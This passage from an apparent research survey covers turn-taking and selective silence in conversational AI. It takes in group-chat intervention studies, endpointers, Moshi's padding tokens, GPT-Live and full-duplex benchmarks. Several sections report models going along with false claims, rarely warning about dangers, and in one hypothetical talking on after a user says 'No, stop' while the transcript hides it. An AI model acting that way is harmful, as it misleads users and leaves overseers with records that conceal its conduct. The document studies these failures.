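
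The best version depends on which score is used. The reinforcement-learning version has the highest balanced accuracy, but about two in three of its messages would be intrusions. The version trained on full replies rarely intrudes, but it speaks so seldom that a group might forget it was there. Nama and colleagues aimed for a false-intervention rate of 10% or less, and suggest letting the agent speak only when the probability of the speak token exceeds a threshold. Setting that threshold requires deciding how many missed remarks are as bad as one interruption, which can't be determined from the training data.

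### Asking the people in the conversation

Researchers can find out more directly when a remark would be welcome by asking the people who would receive it. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations, in groups of two to four, about research topics or plans such as a weekend trip. The participants then reread their conversations and wrote 384 messages containing facts that would have helped. Group members marked the best place for each message and the range in which it would have been acceptable, or said that it should not appear.

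They agreed on a single best place for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one place that everyone accepted. For instance, someone could suggest a snack when food first came up or when the group returned to the subject much later. A label that allows only one right moment would count many acceptable remarks as mistakes.

Wang and colleagues asked 15 models to choose when to send messages that were already written. With the whole transcript in view, the models chose a place that at least one person considered best 57.8% of the time. The rate fell to 19.0% when they saw the conversation one message at a time and could not take back a decision to speak. In that setting, they spoke earlier than anyone considered acceptable in 46.4% of cases and later than anyone considered acceptable in 1.0%. Seeing five messages ahead raised the rate of choosing a best place only to 22.4%.

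People who had not been in the conversations also found the live task hard. They chose somebody's best place 23.7% of the time and spoke too early in 39.7% of cases. The task is hard partly because one premature "yes" ends the attempt. A model with a 5% chance of making that mistake at each message would have a 64% chance of making it within 20 messages.

The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. In 92.8% of cases, the models justified speaking only by saying that the message was relevant at that point. They considered waiting in just 0.14% of cases. A fact about hotel prices may be relevant as soon as someone mentions a trip, but more useful once the group starts choosing a hotel.

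These labels are better than a record of who spoke next. However, participants knew how their conversation had turned out when they chose the best moments, and nobody received the messages live, so the study can't show whether speaking would have helped. It also tests when to speak more than whether to speak, since participants wrote the messages to be useful and only 4% of judgments were that a message should not appear at all.

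Another approach is to have the agent speak only in cases with a checkable answer. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice agent that reads a document before a meeting and speaks up when the group lacks or misstates a fact from it. The agent first waits a few turns so the others can supply or correct the fact themselves. The researchers tested it on generated discussions of 180 research papers, in which they planted errors, gaps and self-corrections.

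Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of the cases where the group corrected itself or answered its own question. It spoke up for 91% of the gaps and 77% of the errors. Many of the errors it missed involved facts from another document that it couldn't check. Judging interventions against a document is a much clearer standard than who spoke next, but it covers only part of what people talk about, since a document can't show whether a group wants, for example, a suggestion for dinner.

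In live video meetings with 23 people, Oh and colleagues also tried a version of their agent that raised its hand and waited for someone to call on it. Participants preferred this to an agent that spoke without asking. Raising a hand lets the group decide whether the agent speaks, though the gesture is still a smaller interruption.

### Adjustable agents

People differ in how much they want an agent to talk, so a designer could also let them adjust how much it speaks. *RESPOND* (Lee, Andrist and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice agent with two settings, each running from 0 to 1. Backchannel intensity controls how often it says things like "mm-hmm", and turn-claim aggressiveness controls how readily it tries to take the floor.

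The settings come from recordings of two-person video calls. For each person, Lee and colleagues calculated the share of the call spent on backchannels and the share spent on other speech. They then rescaled both shares relative to everyone else's, so a setting of 0.2 corresponds to someone who talks more than about 20% of the people in the recordings. During training, the model received these values alongside what each listener did next. Designers can later choose the values. Setting backchannels to 0.1 and turn claims to 0 gives a passive listener, while 0.1 and 0.8 gives an assertive speaker.

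On a test with equal numbers of turn claims, backchannels and silences, the model was right 87% of the time. That figure may be too high because the model could have trained on near copies of the test examples. The researchers cut the calls into five-second windows that overlapped almost completely, then shuffled them before dividing them into training and test sets. On a separate set of face-to-face conversations, the model scored 75.6%, about the same as an earlier text-only system.

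Six people from the researchers' lab community tried the settings. They talked to the agent for 10 to 12 minutes, then adjusted it until they were happy. Three set turn-claim aggressiveness close to 0.2, and participants described high values as "too pushy". Most liked a moderate number of backchannels, as long as they did not come mid-sentence.

This is weak evidence that people prefer a reserved agent, and it comes from one-to-one conversations. A group would also have to agree on a setting. Lowering the setting makes the agent speak less often, but the agent may drop remarks that someone wanted.

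### ChatGPT's group chats

OpenAI tried selective silence on a much larger scale when it began piloting group conversations with ChatGPT on 13 November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later, citing positive early feedback, it announced it was extending the feature to logged-in users worldwide.

According to *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI taught the model to follow the conversation and decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. Users could mention "ChatGPT" in a message to get a reply. The model could also react with an emoji, and each group could give it custom instructions on how to respond. Only ChatGPT's replies counted towards usage limits. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained the model to stay quiet or give any figures on how well it decided when to respond.

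Letting people call on the agent by name was a sensible precaution, because models rely heavily on names. In *Duplex-MPE*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 group scenes in pairs. In one version, a speaker addressed a request to the assistant by name, and in the other only the context showed whom the request was for. Given the transcripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded 64.3 percentage points more often to the named requests. Other changes in wording may explain some of the difference, but an agent that people have to name is still much easier to build than one that can tell from context when they are addressing it.

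Since 9 July 2026, users have been unable to start or join ChatGPT group chats. Members of existing groups can still read their history and, outside the UK, can send messages for as long as OpenAI leaves messaging on. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* describes the feature as a pilot that the company is winding down to simplify the product. The company says it still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative. The notice doesn't mention the model's timing in conversations, so the closure is not evidence that selective silence failed.

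OpenAI has since moved towards shared work, launching ChatGPT Space in September 2026. People and AI can edit the same documents there, Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*. The company's agents for Slack, a workplace chat service, still have to decide when to speak. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* describe a setting that lets an agent's creator choose whether it answers relevant follow-up messages in a thread or only those that mention it.

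## How speech models came to have silence as an output

In a typed chat, the model receives one message after another, without the pauses between them. A voice agent's microphone stays on while the user breathes, hesitates or goes to answer the door, so the system has to handle every silence. For years, most voice systems left this to an endpointer, which decided when the model would reply but not whether it should. Newer speech models produce output continuously, and much of that output is silence.

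### Waiting for a pause

An endpointer usually relies on voice activity detection, or VAD, which distinguishes speech from other sound and from quiet. When the user stops speaking for a set time, the system treats the turn as finished and calls the model. OpenAI's guide for voice-agent developers, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, uses 500 milliseconds in its sample settings. OpenAI's create_response setting, which is on by default, triggers a reply at the end of each detected turn. If a developer turns it off, the application has to decide when to request a reply.

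Suppose Ana says "The coast road is, um", pauses for 1.2 seconds, and adds "longer but prettier". With a silence limit of 500 milliseconds, the system calls the model while she is still looking for the word. With a limit of two seconds, she can finish, but she waits at least two seconds for every answer. Any fixed limit delays every reply by its full length and still cuts off people who pause for longer. A simple endpointer can't predict the end of a turn the way people can.

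Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, which covers its Gemini voice models, recommends a silence limit of 500 to 800 milliseconds and gives the server's default as about 800. With a limit of 100 or 200, the system splits one remark into fragments, and the model transcribes and answers each without the context of the others. But the guide's sample code sets the limit to 100, so a developer who copied it could run into this problem.

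Even Google's default of 800 milliseconds may be too short for someone telling a story. In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) tested speech models on synthetic monologues with a typical pause of about 880 milliseconds at the end of a sentence. An agent with Google's default would try to reply after most of those sentences. Real storytellers may pause more briefly than these synthetic voices, but they also stop to think.

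The detector also runs while the agent is talking. If it detects an interruption, Google's server cancels the rest of the reply and keeps only the part it has already sent. A user who says "mm-hmm" to encourage the agent could stop the reply by accident.

### Guessing whether the user has finished

OpenAI also offers semantic turn detection, which uses the user's words as well as the silence after them. A classifier estimates the probability that the user has finished. If the probability is high, the reply can start immediately. If it is low, as when a remark trails off in "ummm", the system waits longer. Developers can also set how readily the system replies, which changes the maximum wait. OpenAI warns that semantic detection may make responses slower.

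Semantic detection should help Ana, whose "um" shows that she has more to say. It may do less for our trip planner, because "Hold on, let me think" is a complete sentence. A classifier that judges only whether the user has finished could give that sentence a high score and trigger a reply sooner than a simple timer would. Even if the score is low, the system replies when the wait runs out.

Google's "proactive audio" option lets Gemini decline to respond to speech that isn't relevant to it. *Gemini.Types.Live.ProactivityConfig*, from the documentation for the independent software library GeminiEx, gives two examples: speech that is out of context, and a user who hasn't made a request. If Ana turns away from her phone to ask Ben about lunch, the agent can stay silent.

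This option is close to the silent outputs of text agents, since the model can decline to reply after the endpointer detects the end of a turn. Developers have to turn it on; otherwise, the system replies automatically when VAD detects the end of a turn.

### Moshi and its padding

The research lab Kyutai built Moshi, a full-duplex model, without an endpointer. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as one that "always generates sound, either speech or silence". Because its output is continuous, it can start speaking without a separate signal that the user has finished.

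Moshi divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds. Each frame has 17 tokens in parallel streams: eight for the user's audio, eight for Moshi's audio, and one for the text of what Moshi is saying. The model chooses the text token first and uses it to guide its own audio. It also predicts the user's audio, but in a live conversation the software discards that prediction and uses the sound from the microphone. Moshi can therefore hear the user while it talks, and nothing in the streams marks where one turn ends and another begins.

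English speech needs only three or four text tokens per second, so most of Moshi's frames have no new text. Moshi fills these frames with a padding token called PAD, and another token, EPAD, marks the end of the padding just before a new word. Padding makes up about 65% of the text tokens in English conversational speech, so a single PAD may fall within a long word or between two words. When Moshi stays silent, PAD fills the text stream and the audio tokens produce a faint background sound that Défossez and colleagues call "natural silence".

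A chat model's training examples probably contain very few empty replies, but padding was so common in Moshi's that the researchers halved its weight in the first stage of audio training. Moshi still had to learn when people stay quiet, so the researchers used 2,000 hours of telephone calls in which each person was recorded on a separate channel. They picked one person in each call to play Moshi's part, and the model learned to imitate whatever that person did while the other talked, including staying silent. The final stage used more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant.

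### Choosing silence frame by frame

Peng and colleagues measure how likely Moshi is to produce part of a word in frame *t* with this formula:

*P*<sub>text</sub>(*t*) = 1 − *P*(PAD | *t*) − *P*(EPAD | *t*)

Suppose Ana has just said "The coast road is, um". The probabilities below are invented.

| Frame | Ana | P(PAD) | P(EPAD) | P<sub>text</sub> | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finishing "um" | 97% | 2% | 1% | PAD |
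| 2 | Quiet | 94% | 4% | 2% | PAD |
| 3 | Quiet | 88% | 9% | 3% | PAD |
| 4 | Quiet | 80% | 16% | 4% | EPAD |
| 5 | Quiet | 3% | 2% | 95% | "It" |
| 6 | Starting "longer" | 60% | 5% | 35% | PAD |

In frame 4, PAD is five times as likely as EPAD, but the software happens to draw EPAD. A word then becomes very likely in frame 5, and Moshi starts speaking just before Ana does. EPAD usually means that a word is about to start, but the formula counts it as padding and so doesn't reflect this first sign of speech. By frame 6, Moshi's input includes Ana's voice. The software draws PAD there, which could mean that Moshi is giving way to her, or only that it hasn't reached its next word.

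The model makes a new choice between speech and silence in every frame, so even a small chance of speaking adds up over Ana's pause. If that chance were a constant 2% per frame, the model would have a 60% chance of staying quiet for two seconds (0.98<sup>25</sup>) but only an 8% chance of staying quiet for ten (0.98<sup>125</sup>). For a 95% chance of lasting ten seconds, the chance of speaking would have to be at most about 0.04% per frame. Real probabilities aren't constant, and a long run of padding may make more padding likely. Still, to give someone a minute to think, Moshi has to choose silence 750 times in a row.

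Developers can override these choices. Forcing Moshi to produce EPAD makes it start talking at once. Inserting PAD keeps it silent, as Shih, Raj and colleagues point out in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025). A gentler method is to change the raw score the model gives PAD before the software converts the scores into probabilities. *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) connects two copies of Moshi and subtracts a constant from this score to make them speak more often. If PAD has a 90% probability, subtracting 1 from its score lowers that to about 77%.

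This is a crude control, because it makes silence less likely whether or not a reply is due. Padding also separates the words in Moshi's speech, so the change could make Moshi talk faster.

A model can also use the text stream to reason while it is silent. Shih and colleagues trained Moshi to do this, and to begin before the user had finished the question. Writing out its reasoning made the model 2.4 times as accurate on average across a set of spoken reasoning tasks. In this version, a text token no longer means that the model is speaking, so Peng and colleagues' formula would count silent reasoning as speech.

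### Telling a pause from a silence

Moshi uses the same padding when it pauses between its own words and when it listens to someone else. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *An LLM Is All You Need*. They adapted the existing model Qwen3-Omni to work in 80-millisecond frames, with about 30 hours of training on a single graphics processor.

Chen and colleagues argue that letting the model choose any token in each frame is fragile. A stray word while the agent is listening, or a stray gap while it is talking, leaves the model to continue from a sequence unlike anything in the training data. Their software therefore limits the choice. When the agent is silent, it can only stay silent or take the floor. When it is talking, it can produce a word, pause for up to 12 frames (just under a second), or give up the floor. It makes no further choices during a pause.

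These rules resemble Sacks and colleagues' distinction between a pause and a gap. They prevent the agent from saying a stray word while it listens, but it can still start a turn at a bad moment because it gets a new chance to do so in every frame.

All of these models use resources while they are silent. Chen and colleagues' system has to keep running while nobody speaks so that the user can interrupt it, and it must process each 80 milliseconds of audio in no more than 80 milliseconds. Silence also takes up space in the model's context, the stretch of conversation it can use. Moshi's context holds 3,000 frames, or four minutes, however little anyone says. If a user thinks for five minutes, the question they were thinking about may no longer be in the context.

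### Micro-turns

In May 2026, Thinking Machines announced TML-Interaction-Small, which it calls an interaction model. The model handles text, audio and video. It runs in successive micro-turns, taking in 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output in each. It puts these chunks of input and output into a single sequence, whereas Moshi keeps its streams in parallel.

In *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke explains that a language model can't read and write at once, so Thinking Machines' system switches between the two quickly enough to seem continuous. While the user talks, the model mostly outputs silence. It can do something else every 200 milliseconds, or five times per second, compared with 12.5 times for Moshi. Goedecke thinks this interval is a little long, and he noticed uncomfortable lags of about half a second in the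 company's demonstration.

Thinking Machines objects to endpointers because they are much less intelligent than the models they control. A detector that only looks for the end of speech can't identify a mistake worth interrupting the user for. The company wants the model itself to determine whether someone is thinking, correcting themselves or inviting a reply. The model also processes video, so it can respond to something in the video when nobody has spoken.

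Keeping silence in the sequence gives the model a record of how much time has passed. If the trip planner says "Hold on, let me think" and speaks again 40 seconds later, 200 micro-turns separate the two remarks.

The need to respond quickly limits how large the model can be. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time, and Thinking Machines says its larger models are too slow. For harder questions, the interaction model passes the whole conversation to a background model that can take longer to reason. The interaction model keeps listening and talking in the meantime, and adds the results when they fit the conversation. A silent agent may therefore be waiting for the user or for its background model, and the user may not be able to tell which.

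Goedecke doubts that a fast model will easily judge which tasks to hand over. He also wonders whether it will often say something foolish and then correct itself when the better answer arrives. He credits Thinking Machines with building a much larger full-duplex model and adding video, but points out that earlier models already worked in very short steps.

### GPT-Live

OpenAI brought full-duplex speech to ChatGPT on 8 July 2026. The original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the user's speech, another to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, processed and generated audio in one model but still waited for a turn detector before replying. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a model that decides many times per second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. This model is now the default in ChatGPT Voice, and OpenAI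 says it waits while users think and stays quiet when asked.

OpenAI removed the turn detector from the audio path to and from the model. GPT-Live passes harder work to another model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. According to Uberti and Malkani, the server opens a session with that model when the call begins and loads the existing conversation, so the model is ready before GPT-Live needs it.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the length of GPT-Live's steps or describe how the model represents silence, so GPT-Live may not use anything like Moshi's PAD. But OpenAI has had to deal with a similar limit on context. When a conversation gets too long, the server prepares a second copy of the model with a shortened history while the first copy keeps talking, then switches to the second. How well the shortened history preserves long silences probably depends on whether it keeps any record of time.

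Developers have been able to use GPT-Live-1 in their own products since September. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists the voice model at five cents per minute. Charging by the minute suits a system that has to run whether or not anyone is speaking.

### What remains of turns

A conversation with GPT-Live still appears in ChatGPT as a series of messages, because the display and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems work on user and assistant turns. The application server has to reconstruct those turns from a continuous stream of speech.

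Uberti and Malkani explain that the server uses partial transcripts and timing to determine who has the floor, and builds a queue of messages. The newest message is provisional, and its text, timing and speaker can change as more speech arrives. The server makes a message final once someone has held the floor long enough to be identified reliably as the speaker. Doing this too early breaks the history into fragments and may put them in the wrong order, while doing it too late delays the transcript and everything that depends on it.

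This is much like the endpointer's problem, but the mistakes do less harm. When an endpointer made a mistake, it interrupted the user, who heard the interruption before anyone could correct it. A mistake by OpenAI's server changes only the record, and the server can revise a provisional message. The server keeps a provisional version that the display can update and a final version for systems that need a settled transcript.

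Some speech doesn't fit neatly into messages. The server shouldn't always create a separate message when the assistant says "mm hmm" while the user is talking, but it often should when the assistant interrupts with something substantial. The server also tries to keep the assistant's replies coherent on screen when the user speaks in the middle of them. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* advises developers to track the transcript, the audio that has played and the background work separately.

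Developers' tools are often still built around turns. GPT-Live-1 can detect turns for applications that need them. LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, uses an adapter to connect the model to the rest of its software, although GPT-Live controls when each turn starts and stops.

OpenAI hasn't described what its records lose in this process, but the design suggests they could lose several things, most obviously silence, because a message list has no entry for time when nobody spoke. Suppose the planner says "Hold on, let me think", the agent waits 40 seconds, and the planner says "Right, the coast road." In another conversation, the planner asks a question, gets no answer for 40 seconds, and asks again. Either conversation could appear as two user messages in a row or as one long message. The agent was right to stay silent in the first and should have answered in the second, but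 that may be hard to tell from the messages alone.

Overlapping speech may be even harder to recover. If the user says "No, stop" and the agent talks for another three seconds, a tidy transcript might show a complete reply followed by an objection, so a reader couldn't tell that the agent had ignored the user. A transcript could also make a brief, harmless overlap look like an interruption.

Leaving backchannels out of a transcript could matter more for safety. A user might describe a plan to stop taking their medication while the agent says "mhm" and "yeah" at each step. The transcript would show only the user speaking and the agent then giving a sensible warning, though the user may have heard several signs of approval first.

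OpenAI says some of its safeguards can act while GPT-Live is speaking, without waiting for the finished transcript, by steering the model toward a safer response, showing additional safety information or ending the conversation. The server has timing information when it builds each message, so OpenAI could store the silences and overlaps alongside the text, though safety checks that use only the text would still not detect them.

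## What full-duplex models do when they may stay silent

A full-duplex model needs no code word or skip tool to stay silent, because silence is already one of its outputs. It still has to guess whether a pause means the speaker has finished, and it can guess wrong. *One Model Talks Another One Thinks*, a comment on GPT-Live from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concludes that full-duplex "makes the guess redundant" for developers, because the model decides from moment to moment whether to speak or wait. Three experiments from autumn 2026 tested how well these models guess and whether their silence is always a choice.

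### Pauses where a person kept quiet

In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) started with 176 lively, unscripted conversations between two people. They looked for pauses of at least 0.6 seconds in which the listener said nothing and the speaker then went on. They used a language model to help pick the pauses that a system could most easily mistake for the end of a turn. Each system then took the listener's place at 300 of these pauses. It received the conversation so far, then heard the speaker talk, pause and resume in real time.

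Two of the systems, Moshi and PersonaPlex, were full-duplex. NVIDIA built PersonaPlex from Moshi to let developers set the agent's role and voice. The other systems were hosted systems, which run on a company's servers and rely on endpointers.

| System | Stayed silent | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the person resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| PersonaPlex | 22% | 34% | 38% |
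| GPT Realtime, 300 ms silence limit | 1% | 26% | 72% |
| GPT Realtime, 500 ms silence limit | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| GPT Realtime, semantic endpointer | 5% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Grok Voice | 0% | 7% | 86% |

Some rows fall short of 100% because the system made wordless sounds or returned no audio. The semantic endpointer's row covers 173 of the pauses.

Only the full-duplex models regularly stayed silent, and even they spoke during most of the pauses where the person had not spoken. When they spoke during a pause, their first words typically came 0.2 to 0.4 seconds into it. In at least a quarter of those cases, the model was already talking when the pause began, so it wasn't responding to the pause.

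A model that stays silent at 39% of pauses may be choosing well, or it may just speak rarely. Bastani and Modarressi also tested 300 points where the person did reply. Moshi produced no words at 19% of these and PersonaPlex at 3%, so both were silent more often when silence was right. But the models had up to 30 seconds of silence to fill at these points, so even a model that spoke at random would have stayed silent less often there than at a pause.

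The labels are also less certain than they appear in the table. When people relabelled 20 of the pauses, they heard the listener give a backchannel in 7. A model that said "yeah" at the same moment could have been counted as taking the floor.

### How a slow system can look restrained

Grok Voice spoke during only 7% of the pauses because its replies were slow, rather than out of restraint. Its first words came a median of 3.9 seconds after the pause began, while the median pause lasted just under a second. The endpointer had already triggered a reply, but the person had started talking again by the time it arrived.

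GPT Realtime shows the same effect. With the 300-millisecond limit, it usually took about a second to start speaking. It spoke during 5% of pauses shorter than 0.8 seconds and 69% of those longer than 2.5 seconds. Lengthening the limit to 500 milliseconds cut the share of pauses in which it spoke from 26% to 17%, but it stayed silent altogether at only 2% of pauses. With the semantic endpointer set to wait as long as possible, it spoke during only 6% of pauses. Its first words typically came six seconds after the pause had ended, which would be a confusing interruption in a real conversation.

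Full-duplex models can look restrained for the same reason. *D2* (2026) tested one model with audio chunks of different lengths. With 80-millisecond chunks, it avoided taking the turn in 21% of pauses and took about half a second to reply after the user finished. With chunks of just over a second, it avoided taking the turn in 62% of pauses but took 1.4 seconds to reply.

As Bastani and Modarressi point out, the hosted systems' results reflect their configuration rather than the model's judgement, because an endpointer requested a reply whenever speech stopped and the model never had to decide whether one was due. An option that lets the model decline, such as Gemini's proactive audio, might produce quite different figures. Their study also didn't test GPT-Live, and the version of GPT Realtime it used dates from August 2025.

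### When there is a reason to speak

A listener sometimes has to speak up, such as when the speaker is about to do something dangerous. Peng and colleagues tested this with 40 synthetic monologues on everyday topics, each about 50 seconds long. They recorded each one in ten versions that differed only in one passage, the trigger. In the neutral version, the trigger was an ordinary sentence. In others, the speaker asked the model a question, made a false claim, described something dangerous they were about to do, or added 1.5 seconds of silence after the neutral sentence.

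The researchers cut every gap between words except that added silence to at most 0.12 seconds, so that other pauses wouldn't prompt the model to speak. They counted the model as speaking if it began a stretch of at least four words within four seconds of the trigger, which excludes a brief "mhm".

| Trigger | PersonaPlex | Moshi | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 10% | 7% | 0% |
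| Question to the model | 34% | 15% | 1% |
| Speaker can't recall a word | 22% | 8% | 0% |
| False claim | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Danger | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| "That's all from me", then more talk | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| 1.5 seconds of silence | 83% | 12% | 98% |

MiniCPM-o 4.5, another full-duplex model, behaved almost exactly like a system with an endpointer. It ignored what the speaker said and started talking when they stopped. PersonaPlex responded to some of the words, but silence had by far the largest effect. If our trip planner said "Hold on, let me think" and went quiet, PersonaPlex would probably start talking within a few seconds, unless the request for time kept it quiet, which Peng and colleagues didn't test.

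The false claims did not make PersonaPlex or Moshi noticeably more likely to speak. The models may have detected the errors but had no pause in which to respond, so the researchers added 1.5 seconds of silence after the trigger. PersonaPlex then spoke in 79% of trials with a false claim, 82% with a danger and 83% with a neutral sentence. Moshi spoke in 21% of trials with a false claim, 21% with a danger and 12% with a neutral sentence, which was the only clear sign in these tests that content affected whether a model spoke.

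Giving the models permission to interrupt made little difference. In one test, the speaker first asked the model to interrupt immediately if the speaker said anything wrong. PersonaPlex then spoke after 10% of false claims and 9% of neutral sentences, while Moshi spoke after 8% of false claims and 11% of neutral sentences.

The models were not close to speaking, either. The researchers measured how much probability each model assigned to words instead of padding in the two seconds after the trigger. A direct question raised this probability by 13 percentage points in Moshi and 7 in PersonaPlex, while a false claim lowered it slightly in both.

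In a last test, the speaker stopped for ten seconds after the trigger. PersonaPlex spoke in almost every trial, and an automated judge found that most of both models' replies to direct questions were relevant. But only 14% of Moshi's replies to false claims and 15% of PersonaPlex's challenged the claim, and many of the others went along with it. When the trigger was a danger, 4% of Moshi's replies and 7% of PersonaPlex's included a warning. Tact therefore probably doesn't explain the models' earlier silence after false claims, since they rarely corrected those claims even when they were free to talk.

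Peng and colleagues leave open whether the models missed the problems or noticed them and failed to act. The replies come from two models with about seven billion parameters each, and a larger model might recognise more errors. The experiment also has no human comparison. People often avoid correcting someone in mid-sentence, so a low rate of interruption after a false claim isn't necessarily wrong, though silence about a danger is much harder to defend.

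### Silence as a breakdown

*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) ran five full-duplex models for far longer than most tests do. In 40 runs per model, the model listened to one side of a recorded conversation for up to an hour. In another 40, it talked for up to 20 minutes with a partner whose lines came from a language model.

In one run, PersonaPlex first said its name was Alex and asked where the other person was. Six minutes in, it was repeating a phrase about going back to your normal life. It was silent from the ninth minute to the tenth, and by the thirteenth it was producing strings of unrelated words.

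Kim and colleagues defined a prolonged silence as two minutes in a row with fewer than three words in each. During the hour-long replays, this happened in all 40 of Moshi's runs and 85% of PersonaPlex's. Both models eventually produced gibberish in every run. BayLing-Duplex, which keeps its whole history until it runs out of space, fell silent in every run within 17.5 minutes.

Changing the models' memory gives evidence that these silences are breakdowns, although two quiet minutes might be reasonable while somebody tells a long story. As a model runs, it caches intermediate results for each past frame and uses them to produce the next one. Moshi and PersonaPlex keep only the latest four minutes of these results, discarding the oldest as new ones arrive.

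When the researchers varied the size of this window, silence began after about 1.6 times its length and gibberish after about 2.7 times, or roughly six and a half and eleven minutes for a four-minute window. If the models had been choosing to listen, the start of their silence should have depended on the conversation rather than on the size of the window.

Kim and colleagues trace the problem to the first entry in the cache, which the model computes with nothing before it. Each training sample starts with an empty cache, so this entry is always present during training. In a long conversation, the model discards it after four minutes and continues without it, which never happens in training. The researchers confirmed in Moshi's fine-tuning code that samples start with an empty cache, but the earlier training code isn't public. When they kept a single early entry in the cache, only the first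 one prevented gibberish in every run. Keeping more entries made no further difference.

Their remedy needs no retraining. It keeps the first entry permanently, and this change alone raised the share of Moshi's runs without prolonged silence from zero to 67.5%. It also lowers the scores of recently used words to prevent repetition. That alone would make padding, and therefore silence, more likely, so it raises all word scores to compensate. Finally, if both the model and the user have been quiet for a long time, it gradually lowers the padding token's score.

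With all these changes, prolonged silence occurred in 7.5% of Moshi's replays and 47.5% of PersonaPlex's. In nearly all the affected runs, PersonaPlex started speaking again within a minute. In the conversations with a live partner, each kind of failure occurred in at most 10% of runs.

The last adjustment could cause trouble for an agent that has a good reason to be quiet. If the trip planner asks for ten minutes to study a map, the agent and the user will both be silent, and the software will make the agent more and more likely to interrupt as the silence continues, regardless of why it began.

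### How benchmarks score silence

*Full-Duplex-Bench* (2025) scores a model partly by its turn-over rate, the share of samples in which it takes the turn. The rate should be low when the user has only paused and high when the user has finished, so the two rates have to be read together.

The result also depends on which speech is counted. In the published scores that Chen and colleagues reproduce, Moshi took the turn in 98% of recorded pauses and GPT-Realtime in 12%. But in Bastani and Modarressi's experiment, Moshi spoke during 29% of pauses, while GPT-Realtime eventually replied to nearly all of them.

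The counting rule is a likely reason for the difference in Moshi's results. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) points out that Full-Duplex-Bench can count speech from before the pause as taking the turn. It counted only speech that began during the pause or up to 0.4 seconds before it. On recordings from the same collection of video calls, Moshi's rate was 25.5% and PersonaPlex's 33.3%, close to what Bastani and Modarressi found. Bastani and Modarressi attribute the difference for hosted systems to the set-up. Other tests let the provider's turn detector decide when the user had finished, whereas Bastani and Modarressi requested a reply as soon as a silence-based endpointer fired.

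Fukuda and colleagues also found the best evidence that Moshi can distinguish a pause from the end of a turn. When Moshi heard only the current turn, it took the floor just 2.5 percentage points more often at changes of speaker than at pauses. When it had also heard both sides of the preceding conversation, the difference was 54 points. The measure counts replies within ten seconds at a change of speaker but only those during the pause otherwise, so some difference would appear even if Moshi spoke at random, but this can't explain why hearing the earlier conversation made the difference so much larger. Tests that play a model one isolated turn may therefore underestimate this ability.

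*TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on 30 hours of conversation between voice actors, with three people labelling each recording. A system has to respond when a speaker's turn ends, and responding at a pause after which the same speaker continues counts as a false positive. The benchmark ranks systems by the share of turn ends they detect, but places any system with a false-positive rate above 15% below all the others, so a system cannot rank first by always staying silent or by responding at every pause.

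| System | Turn ends detected | False positives at pauses | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's silence-based endpointer | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s |
| OpenAI's semantic endpointer | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s |
| Voice activity projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 0.70 s |

Voice activity projection, which did best, predicts who will be speaking in the next few moments. It doesn't produce replies, so a developer would have to connect it to a model that does.

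Moshi had a low false-positive rate, but it missed three-quarters of the turn ends. Jiang and colleagues report that it gradually fell silent over long sessions, and Kim and colleagues found much the same. A model that failed this way would still do well on a benchmark that scored only pauses.

### Scoring by what the speaker wants

All these benchmarks treat a reply as right once the speaker has finished. In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) argue that whether a reply is right depends on what the speaker wants. Someone who asks "Who even plans these roads?" may not want an answer, and someone searching for a word may welcome a reply before they have finished.

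Their benchmark, TACT, sorts 9,728 moments from conversations into six intents, and for each one estimates how often silence is acceptable:

- The speaker wants an immediate answer: 5%
- The speaker has said something that calls for thought before a reply: 40%
- The speaker is inviting a backchannel or similar help: 45%
- The speaker has abandoned the turn: 50%
- The speaker has asked a rhetorical question or made a similar remark: 85%
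- The speaker is holding the floor: 90%

"Hold on, let me think" would presumably belong in the last group.

TACT then compares the system's timing with that of people in the same situation. The timing score for one moment is:

score = 1 − (1/*W*) ∫ *w*(*t*) [*P*(*t*) − *R*(*t*)]² d*t*

Here *t* runs from two seconds before the decision point, usually the end of a turn, to five seconds after it. *P*(*t*) is the probability that a person would have started to respond by time *t*, given the speaker's likely intent. *R*(*t*) is 0 until the system responds and 1 from then on, so it stays at 0 if the system says nothing. The weight *w*(*t*) is larger at times when people usually respond to that intent, and *W* is the total weight.

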